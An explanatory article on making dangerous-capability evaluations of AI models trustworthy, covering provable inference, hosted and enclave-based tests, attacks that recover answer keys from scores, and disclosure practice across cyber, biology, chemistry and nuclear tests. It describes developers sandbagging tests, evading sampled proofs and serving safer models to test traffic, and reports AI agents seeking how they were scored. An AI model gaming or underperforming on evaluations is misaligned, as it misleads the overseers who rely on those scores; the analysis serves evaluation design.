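*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system and compares it with two others, zkLLM and FlashProve. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic collaborators and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The speed and overhead figures for FlashProve below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

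| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time | 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor; 72 to 94 times the cost of normal running | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor; 41 to 50 times the time of normal running | No |

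*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its method to DeepSeek-V3, which is larger still, but acknowledges that the method remains computationally intensive on ordinary processors. Speed depends heavily on the hardware and software. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of 16 tokens on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

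Proving the answers to a short test is practical at the best of these speeds. FlashProve handles requests of up to 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers one token of the reply, which is enough for a single-letter answer. If the brewery model were Llama 4 Maverick, the model FlashProve used, generating 200 such proofs would take about half an hour on one graphics processor. Checking them would take about an hour.

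Longer answers cost more to prove. The brewery team allowed 2,000 tokens per answer, which would fit within Sable's 4,096. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 200 proofs would take about five hours and cost about $13 at the prices Solberg used. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 would reveal all its weights.

Proving scores on tests of AI agents is still far from feasible. The longest run that Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens, while Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens on one task, 61 times as many. The work needed to prove a run also grows faster than the run's length.

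FlashProve and Sable prove that a model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt, so whoever checks the proofs would normally see the questions and answers. For now, their most realistic use in hazardous-capability testing is to help an attester who is allowed to read the test but doesn't trust the developer's record of the model's answers.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that these proofs cover a converted version of the model instead of the one customers use. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers in ways that vary slightly with the hardware and workload. The proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so developers must first convert the model, and the converted version sometimes answers differently.

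The difference could matter in a close result. On a broad academic test, two of Solberg's converted models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. On the brewery test, 1.6 points is about three questions, and the model passed its threshold by four. Solberg proposes that companies serve the converted version to customers. An easier option for evaluations would be to run the test on both versions and report both scores, although only the converted version's score would come with a proof.

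Song instead proposes recording the original model's calculations as it runs and proving a random sample of them. This would catch a company that secretly replaced its model with a cheaper one, since most of the calculations would be wrong. But at the default setting, the method isn't guaranteed to catch changes that affect less than half of the tokens in a reply. A developer that wanted a lower score could leave 2,000 tokens of the model's reasoning unaltered and change only the final letter.

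## Tests that outsiders can query but not read

Proving a score is still expensive. A hosted test, which someone other than the developer runs or marks, is a cheaper way to get a believable score.

### Who sees what

The test holder usually keeps the answer key and sends the questions to the developer's model through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. The developer doesn't have to share the model's weights. But the questions reach the developer's computers, where whoever keeps the logs can read them. The holder can ask the developer to sign a contract or switch off logging. Even then, questions could end up in training data by accident, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The holder also has to trust the developer about which model is answering. Neither problem arises with an open-weight model, which the holder can download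 and test on its own computers.

Alternatively, the holder can give the developer the questions and mark the answers that come back. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, works like this. The developer reads every question but reveals nothing about its model except the answers. The developer could easily cheat on a test of dangerous knowledge by handing in wrong answers on purpose.

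The remaining option is for both sides to load their secrets into secure hardware that neither can read. The hardware runs the test and releases only what the two sides have agreed to release.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the key | Who sees the model's answers | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder queries the model | The holder and whoever keeps the developer's logs | The holder | Both | The developer |
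| Developer submits answers | Both | The holder | Both | The developer |
| Secure hardware | The holder | The holder | Whoever they agree on | The developer |

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets. The table supports this, since the holder always reveals its questions unless secure hardware is used, while the developer never has to reveal its weights.

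### How a total gives away the answers

A developer that has the questions and can submit answers repeatedly can recover the key from the scores. For the 200 brewery questions, changing one answer at a time takes at most 401 submissions, as explained earlier, but the average is lower. If the attacker starts with random guesses, changing an answer raises the total a quarter of the time and lowers it a quarter of the time, and either result settles the question. In the other half of cases the total stays the same and the attacker needs one more submission. The expected number is

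1 + 200 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 301

An attacker who starts with the brewery model's answers needs only about 252 submissions, because the 124 questions the model answered correctly take one each. It helps the attacker much more if the holder returns a total for each of the five themes. The attacker can then test one question from every theme at once, which cuts the maximum from 401 submissions to 81.

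Better strategies could need even fewer submissions, but none can guarantee recovering the whole key in fewer than 53. There are 4²⁰⁰ possible keys, so the key contains 400 bits of information. Each total can take 201 values and therefore reveals at most 7.65 bits.

Attackers don't need the whole key to inflate a score. The computer scientists Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on tests with two possible answers per question:

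1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of those sheets gave.

Each sheet that beats 50% agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. If the brewery test had 200 true-or-false questions, an attacker who knew nothing about beer could use 50 random sheets to produce a final sheet that scored about 61%, or 400 to produce one that scored about 79%.

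These attacks do less harm when the questions are secret. An attacker would recover only a list of letters, which is useless to a saboteur who doesn't know the questions. A cheating developer could still build a fake model that recites the letters in order, but the holder can prevent this by shuffling the questions and options each time. The model itself may also be a threat to the answer key, since METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had sought information on how they were scored.

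### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a limit on submissions. With ten submissions, an attacker who changes one answer at a time learns the answers to about six questions. This doesn't make any single score less precise, but it may stop an honest developer from averaging over several runs. The limit works only if the holder knows who is submitting, because an attacker can otherwise open more accounts.

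A limit also makes selective reporting harder. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best one. A developer that wanted to look safe would publish the lowest score instead. If 27 identical copies of the brewery model took the test, luck alone would put the lowest score at about 58.5%, below the 60% threshold. The holder can expose this by publishing the number of submissions with the score.

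Rounding scores protects the answer key less than it appears to. Suppose the holder rounds every score to the nearest 5 points, or ten questions. Changing one answer then usually leaves the published score the same. But an attacker can search for an answer sheet that scores just below a rounding boundary, where one more right answer raises the published score by 5 points. After that search, recovering the key takes about 450 submissions on average and 600 at most. Honest users also lose information. For example, the brewery model's 62% would appear as 60%, which is exactly the threshold.

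Random noise protects the key better. If the holder adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, an attacker would have to submit each altered sheet about 250 times and average the results to tell whether changing one answer affected the score. The holder can block this by always returning the same noisy score for the same sheet. But the attacker could submit different random sheets and calculate which answers correlate with higher scores. By a rough estimate, 1,200 submissions would recover about 95% of the key.

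| Defence | Standard error of the published score | Submissions needed to recover the key one answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 points | 301 on average |
| Ten submissions per developer | 3.4 points | Not possible with one account |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 points | 3.7 points | About 450 on average, after a short search |
| Noise of 2 points | 4.0 points | About 250 for each change |

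For a hazardous test, a strict limit on how many times each vetted user can take it is probably the best of these. Few people have a legitimate reason to take such a test hundreds of times.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted to allow unlimited submissions without letting the leaderboard drift away from the truth. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. It works with error rates, so a score of 62% is an error of 38%. Let L(t) be the error of submission t on the test, R(t) the published error and η (eta) the margin. The first submission always counts as an improvement. After that, the rule is:

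- If L(t) < R(t−1) − η, publish L(t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish R(t−1) again.

Suppose the margin is 5 points. The brewery model's error of 38% rounds to 40%, so the published score is 60%. To change the published score, the next submission needs more than 65%, or at least 131 right answers. Someone who changes one answer on the first sheet sees 60% again, whether the new answer is right or wrong.

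Each update lowers the published error by at least η, so there can be at most 1/η + 1 updates, or 21 with a margin of 5 points. An attacker can submit thousands of sheets but gets very little information back. This leads to the guarantee, in which n is the number of questions and "true error" means the error on the whole pool that the questions came from:

P(|lowest true error so far − R(t)| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1)

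With a suitable margin, the Ladder's worst-case error grows in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-sheet attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). If submissions to the brewery test rose from 100 to 10,000, the Ladder's bound would grow by about 14%, while √k would grow tenfold.

But the guarantee is useless for a test as small as the brewery one. After 100 submissions to a 200-question test, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 57 points of the true score. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 34,000 questions. These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated leaderboard based on 4,000 answers and found that scores from Kaggle's method soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's stayed close to the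 true score. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

Those experiments used a version that calculates its margin from the submissions. It publishes a score only if the improvement is greater than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences from the best sheet so far. If an attacker corrects one of 200 answers, the improvement and the required margin are both exactly 0.5 points, so the published score doesn't change. But correcting two answers at once does change it, so a patient attacker could work out the key two answers at a time. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that their use of the significance test is mainly heuristic.

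Extra accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

The Ladder also tracks only the best score so far, whereas most hazardous-capability evaluations must produce a score for every model, including one that has become less capable after unlearning. It would suit elicitation better. A holder could run one Ladder per model while evaluators tried different prompts, and the published figure would approximate the best performance any of them had elicited.

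### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, is the most developed hosted test of AI safety. It tests whether chatbots resist prompts in 12 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025), and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. It therefore measures safeguards more than capability, but it faces the same problem of keeping questions secret.

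Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Each has 12,000 prompts per language. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to take the test:

| Test | Prompts | Who can read the prompts | Grader | Can the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
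| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Users who accept MLCommons' licence | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Users who accept MLCommons' licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons | Private | Yes |

The online practice test uses a random half of the full prompt set, so MLCommons expects practice results to be very close to the official ones. Keeping the grader private also matters, because a developer with access to it could train a model to satisfy the grader without making the model any safer.

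A random split also helps detect cheating. A system should do about equally well on both halves unless its developer has trained it on the public practice prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 2% of the hidden prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.35 percentage points, so a rate of 1% on the practice prompts would be strong evidence of training on them. MLCommons prohibits publishing practice results, which stops companies from advertising them as official scores but also prevents outsiders from publishing this comparison. MLCommons could solve this by publishing both scores itself.

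Hidden prompts also become less useful over time, because every official test of a proprietary system sends them to its developer. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a process for retiring prompts that no longer distinguish between systems and replacing them with new ones from a reserve. Rotation makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the new prompts may be easier or harder. MLCommons plans to use item response theory, the statistical method behind exams like the SAT, to measure how prompts perform and keep the mix of difficulty stable. It also argues that the method should be open even though the prompts are private.

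Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger a developer's defences against abuse, so MLCommons has agreements with developers to let its prompts through on approved channels. This lets developers identify which requests are part of a test. A dishonest company could answer those requests with a safer model than its customers get. MLCommons could check for this by sending a small random sample of prompts through ordinary accounts.

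### Biology tests for developers

The holders of some biology tests let developers run them. SecureBio's BioTIER, for example, tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues offer it to AI developers to use before they release a model, while the public sees a tracker of refusal rates. Access depends on the prompts as well as the person, and biosecurity researchers would need additional in-depth vetting for the most dangerous set of prompts.

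Developers can use the prompts to fix gaps in their safeguards, but they could also train a model to refuse these 398 dangerous prompts and few others. SecureBio could guard against this by withholding some prompts and running them after release, as MLCommons does with its official test.

SecureBio also runs capability tests on leading models itself. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes three: the Virology Capabilities Test, ABC-Bench and ABLE, which measures how well models use specialised biological AI tools such as AlphaFold. Readers can follow the results on SecureBio's dashboard without seeing the questions.

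### How secure hardware works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave, and anyone can check the signature against the maker's certificates. Engineers call this remote attestation, but it only identifies the software and doesn't involve an expert vouching for a test.

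The hash means something only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally they can read the source code, build the program themselves and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, that works roughly as follows:

1. One side rents and starts an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
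2. Both sides check the signed hash.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. The developer uploads its weights and code in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its questions and code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. If some of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
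6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they have chosen and shuts down.

Using an enclave takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires more trust. A flaw in the chip or a leak of its secret key would break the protection, and researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves. Scores can also still reveal answers, so the two sides need to limit the number of runs.

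### What the trials measured

In 2024, OpenMined ran a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computation. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reviewing and approving the evaluation, even though everyone was on the same call. No real secrets were involved, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve its main goal.

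In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the costs more carefully. They ran a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave on an ordinary processor, with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The full model did not fit in the enclave's memory, so they stored its weights less precisely.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
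| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost roughly twice as much as using the same kind of processor without one. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times as much, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. If every brewery answer used its full 2,000 tokens, the test would take about two and a half days and cost $23 in the enclave, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the graphics processor.

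The enclave itself had no clear effect on accuracy, since chance could explain the differences among the first three scores. The compressed model scored 7.5 points below the uncompressed one, but Schnabl and colleagues also mention a figure of 54.6% for the uncompressed model, so part of the gap may come from how they counted unreadable answers. As with the converted models that developers need for proofs, even a small loss of accuracy could change a close result.

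Their design also lets customers check the result later. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a customer uses the model in another enclave, that enclave can confirm that the weights match the record.

Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which made a larger trial possible. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that two outside organisations had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed before, including some about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. AVERI's own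 staff decrypted and graded the responses to the AILuminate prompts.

This was the first time two organisations had put a leading company's proprietary model and someone else's secret test into the same enclave. But the protection was weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. Trask and colleagues argue for enclaves on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against the user. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The enclave also ran some proprietary Google code that AVERI could not fully inspect. AVERI knew and accepted this. The evaluators were therefore still trusting Google to some extent, though much less than if they had sent their prompts through an ordinary API. Running the next trial on another company's cloud would remove much of this weakness.

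The technical report gives no scores or speed measurements. Its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from tests that the chip maker Nvidia published in 2023. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle, as in the 2024 pilot, is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

Model size is another obstacle, because the trial used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the largest models need many processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted results from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a system that runs on many. For now, enclaves suit small models and short tests. OpenMined and the US standards agency NIST are collaborating to develop private evaluations and inform voluntary standards.

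### What outsiders can check

Hosting is the best form of partial disclosure for reruns. The holder can put the same 200 questions to each new model and compare the results. Anyone who doubts an old score can ask for a repeat, provided the developer still offers the old model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that independent replication depends on continued access to a model after newer versions have replaced it.

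A hosted test with bad questions can give the same wrong result every time, and outsiders have to trust the holder, which may have its own interests. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies that run private tests may also do business with the developers they test. If they also sell training data, their tests may favour models trained on it, because the same experts' preferences shape both. A random sample of questions or a detailed attestation would help, as with any secret test.

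Outsiders can learn something about a test's validity by choosing carefully who or what takes it. If the brewery team let people take the test under supervision, a sceptic could send ten professional brewers and ten novices. If the professionals did no better, the test probably doesn't measure brewing knowledge. A sceptic could also ask the holder to test a model that has never seen any text about beer, which should score close to 25%.

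The same approach can reveal shortcuts without anyone outside the brewery team reading the questions. An enclave can run any program that both sides approve, so a sceptic could submit one that ignores the question and always picks the longest option. If it scored 46%, as this trick does on WMDP's biology questions, everyone would know that the test had the same flaw.

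## How disclosure differs across cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear evaluations

Developers disclose much more about some dangerous-capability tests than others. Anyone can download a complete hacking test, including the solutions, but the public may not learn how many questions a nuclear test contains. One reason is that only some dangerous information goes out of date.

Suppose the brewery team learns four secrets while writing its test:

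- A common tank thermostat accepts a factory password over the internet.
- A certain wild yeast survives normal cleaning.
- A small dose of an industrial cleaner ruins beer, but only licensed firms can buy the cleaner.
- A certain brewing method is secret by law, whoever works it out.

The thermostat flaw resembles a secret in cybersecurity because the manufacturer can issue an update. If 1,000 breweries use the thermostat and half of those still exposed install the update each month, 125 are exposed after three months and about 16 after six. The fact about the yeast resembles a secret in biology. No update can change the yeast, so the fact will be just as useful to a saboteur in ten years. The fact about the cleaner resembles a secret in chemistry. The cleaner will also go on ruining beer, but a saboteur has to obtain some. The brewing method resembles a nuclear weapons secret because it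 stays secret until the government decides otherwise, even if it has become harmless.

### Cyber: open tests and deadlines for open flaws

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench is a public set of 40 such challenges from past hacking competitions. CyberGym, also public, uses real flaws that maintainers of open-source software have already fixed. Publishing these tests gives attackers little they could use against up-to-date systems.

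Open cyber tests are also unusually easy to check, because a model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. For its report on Code World Model, Meta gave each model ten 15-minute attempts at every Cybench challenge. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 challenges. The published rates by difficulty imply that it solved seven easy challenges, two medium ones and one hard one, which matches the total. The figures for the three comparison models add up too. Readers can also download the challenges and the model and repeat the test.

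The best-known public tests are appearing less often in reports on the strongest models. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported Cybench and CyberGym results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on four other capability tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Anthropic probably changed tests because the older ones had become too easy. Meta's results show that Cybench can still measure smaller models.

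Developers also keep some cyber tests private. Meta wrote 12 templates for challenges that require a working exploit, and its model solved one. Each template can generate many versions with different memory layouts. Anthropic used 23 private challenges made with the security firm Irregular. Private challenges may be of little use to a criminal. Unlike in biology, developers keep them secret mainly to guard against contamination, because contestants often publish their solutions to old challenges.

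Official institutes are less open than competition organisers. The UK's AI Security Institute reports how far models get through simulated attacks on its practice networks. It has not released the networks, so outsiders can't examine the planted flaws or judge how closely the networks resemble a real company's. The institute has a good reason to keep the route through a network secret, since it would have to build a new network if models learned it. It could still let an outside security expert inspect a network and publish an attestation.

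The most sensitive cyber information concerns unfixed software flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who get a fixed time to repair it before the finder publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, popularised a 90-day deadline. The deadline exists because some companies used to ignore private reports for years.

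Users also need time to install a patch. If the thermostat's maker issued its update 60 days after the report, publication on day 90 would reveal the flaw while 500 breweries were still exposed. Waiting until day 135, the limit Anthropic set for the flaws behind its published hashes, would reduce that number to about 180.

AI strains this system because a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose a volunteer maintains a program and can fix two flaws a week. If a developer's model reports 100 flaws at once, the volunteer will have fixed about 38 by the deadline on day 135, when the other 62 would become public. A longer deadline would help, but would also give criminals with similar models more time to find the same flaws. Developers that report flaws in bulk should probably supply patches as well.

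Publishing details of a flaw carries some risk even after the flaw is fixed. The technique for exploiting it may work on other software, and some factory and hospital equipment never receives updates. These are reasons to withhold a complete working exploit for longer than a description of the flaw, but they hardly justify withholding a set of old competition puzzles.

### Biology: detailed scores and hidden content

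Vaccines and treatments can reduce the danger from a pathogen, but they take far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, and some pathogens have neither. Developers therefore have to assume that a dangerous biological detail will stay dangerous after they publish it.

Developers still publish a good deal about their biology tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic also published its thresholds, under which an improvement of up to 2.8-fold was acceptable and one of 5-fold or more would add significant risk. It withheld the plans and the detailed marking scheme.

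Readers can tell from these numbers alone that the true improvement could easily be above 2.8-fold, because each average has a margin of 13 points. Anthropic similarly judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

Other biology results stay private. In the same card, Anthropic said that some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests were too sensitive to publish, but that it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. The public tends to learn least about government tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent a week testing how well Claude Opus 4.6 could help biology experts "in a national security context". In the model's card, Anthropic describes the purpose of the test but not its findings, although it does summarise the findings of its own panel of more than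 a dozen experts.

Meta sorts its tests by hazard, which makes its choices easier to follow:

| Category | What the tests cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Tests that anyone can obtain | WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-Bench |
| Private, dual-use | Skills with both harmless and harmful uses | Virology Capabilities Test |
| Private, high-risk | Work that leads directly to harmful agents, or deliberate stand-ins for it | Human Pathogen Capability Test |

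Readers get scores even for the high-risk tests, in line with the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.

Developers also test models on harmless substitutes for hazardous tasks. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which concern unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, partly because the questions don't create information hazards. The model scored about 60%, compared with 14% for biology PhDs on a subset of the questions. The harmless subject made the score publishable, but Anthropic calls the test a weak signal and says it is unclear what score should count as a pass.

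*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but objects that readers don't know what result would have shown that it had. Anthropic could publish that criterion without revealing any biology.

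Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in grading. In September 2026, Anthropic said it intended to stop reporting SecureBio's test of whether models can get DNA orders past suppliers' checks. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not produce a working virus. Readers know about this flaw because Anthropic disclosed it, whereas anyone who ran a capture-the-flag test could discover a fault in its grader.

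That DNA test is also an exception to the rule that biology can't be patched. A supplier can update its screening software, so a method of evading it may stop working, just as an exploit does after a patch. Evaluators who discover such a method could report it privately to suppliers and publish an outline once the suppliers have fixed the flaw. The outline should cover only the screening failure, because the virus an evader hoped to make would still be dangerous.

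### Chemistry: few tests to disclose

The main problem in chemistry is a shortage of tests. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions are the only widely used public set on chemical weapons knowledge, and Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have all used them. Meta's report has a combined chapter on chemical and biological risks, but the chapter's only chemistry test is the chemistry part of WMDP, and all its private tests are about biology.

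Several developers have skipped chemistry or done little on it:

- **Anthropic** ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it gave priority to biology. It relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes instead. The Future of Life Institute lists no internal or external chemical tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **OpenAI** treated GPT-5 as highly capable in a combined biological and chemical category, but the Future of Life Institute lists only biology tests for it.
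- **Google DeepMind** tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on WMDP's chemistry questions. Its experts' open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear subjects but apparently not chemical ones.

Practice has since improved a little. Anthropic had three chemistry experts rate Mythos 5.1 in 2026, although all its automated weapons tests were still biological. Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam has a separate section on chemical weapons.

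Developers can defend giving biology priority over chemistry. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so a chemical attack is less likely to cause a global disaster than the release of a contagious virus. But this is a reason to test chemistry less, not to disclose less about the tests that exist, since a less severe worst outcome should also weaken the case for secrecy.

International law shapes the tests that do exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lists certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three published schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses outside weapons, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in large quantities. Member states must declare many activities involving these chemicals and accept inspections.

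The treaty's schedules give evaluators an agreed set of subjects to ask about, and some of those subjects are less risky to name because the names have been public for decades. Naming a pathogen in a biology question can reveal which organism worries the evaluators, but naming a scheduled chemical reveals nothing beyond what the treaty already lists. Production methods are still hazardous, so a question that mentioned one would need the same redactions as a biology question.

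Relying on the schedules could also make a test too narrow. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. A model might know little about the well-known agents yet help an expert with an unlisted one, and a test built from the schedules would miss this. A question about an unlisted chemical is also more hazardous to publish, because the choice of chemical may itself give readers new information.

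Export controls affect who can see a test. WMDP checked its questions against the US Export Administration Regulations, under which showing controlled know-how to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. The regulations generally don't apply to unclassified information that is freely available. A developer could therefore need a licence to share a private question set with a foreign evaluator, while posting the same questions online might fall outside the rules. The controls also apply to some biological and cyber information, so they don't explain why chemistry has fewer tests.

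### Nuclear: information that is secret from the start

In the US, nuclear information in a category called Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines the category, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for them, and the use of such material to produce energy.

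It is unclear how far this rule can bind private citizens. In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court settled the question.

A company physicist who writes a correct answer key for a nuclear evaluation might legally be creating Restricted Data, even without using any secret documents. A model's answers might raise the same problem. A physicist without a security clearance also could not check the key against classified information. The safest course is to let government experts write, run and mark the evaluation.

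Grading can also leak secrets. Suppose a government holds the answer key to the brewery test and returns a mark for each of the model's answers. The brewery team would then have 124 confirmed secrets, because it would know which 124 answers were correct. A total score of 124 would not confirm any individual answer. Similarly, an official who marks a guess about a weapon as correct confirms what had been only a rumour.

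Anthropic's arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has been in place since early 2024 and follows this logic. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment, and Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own for Opus 4. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Anthropic therefore doesn't know all the details itself, whereas in biology a developer usually knows them and withholds them from the public.

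### The nuclear classifier

Some numbers did emerge from a related project. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its purpose as telling a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. The work went roughly as follows:

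1. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Starting from examples supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmless and some concerning.
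4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Readers can work out more than Anthropic stated. If c is the share of concerning prompts in the test, the only errors were the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

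0.052 × c = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

and c is about 73%. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, there were more than 300 prompts. The percentages fit about 12 misses among roughly 230 concerning prompts, and no mistakes on about 85 harmless ones.

The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 85 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small we can be 95% confident only that it wrongly flags fewer than about 3.5% of similar prompts. Even a 1% rate could be a serious problem, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are concerning. At a 1% rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about one flag in 12 would be right.

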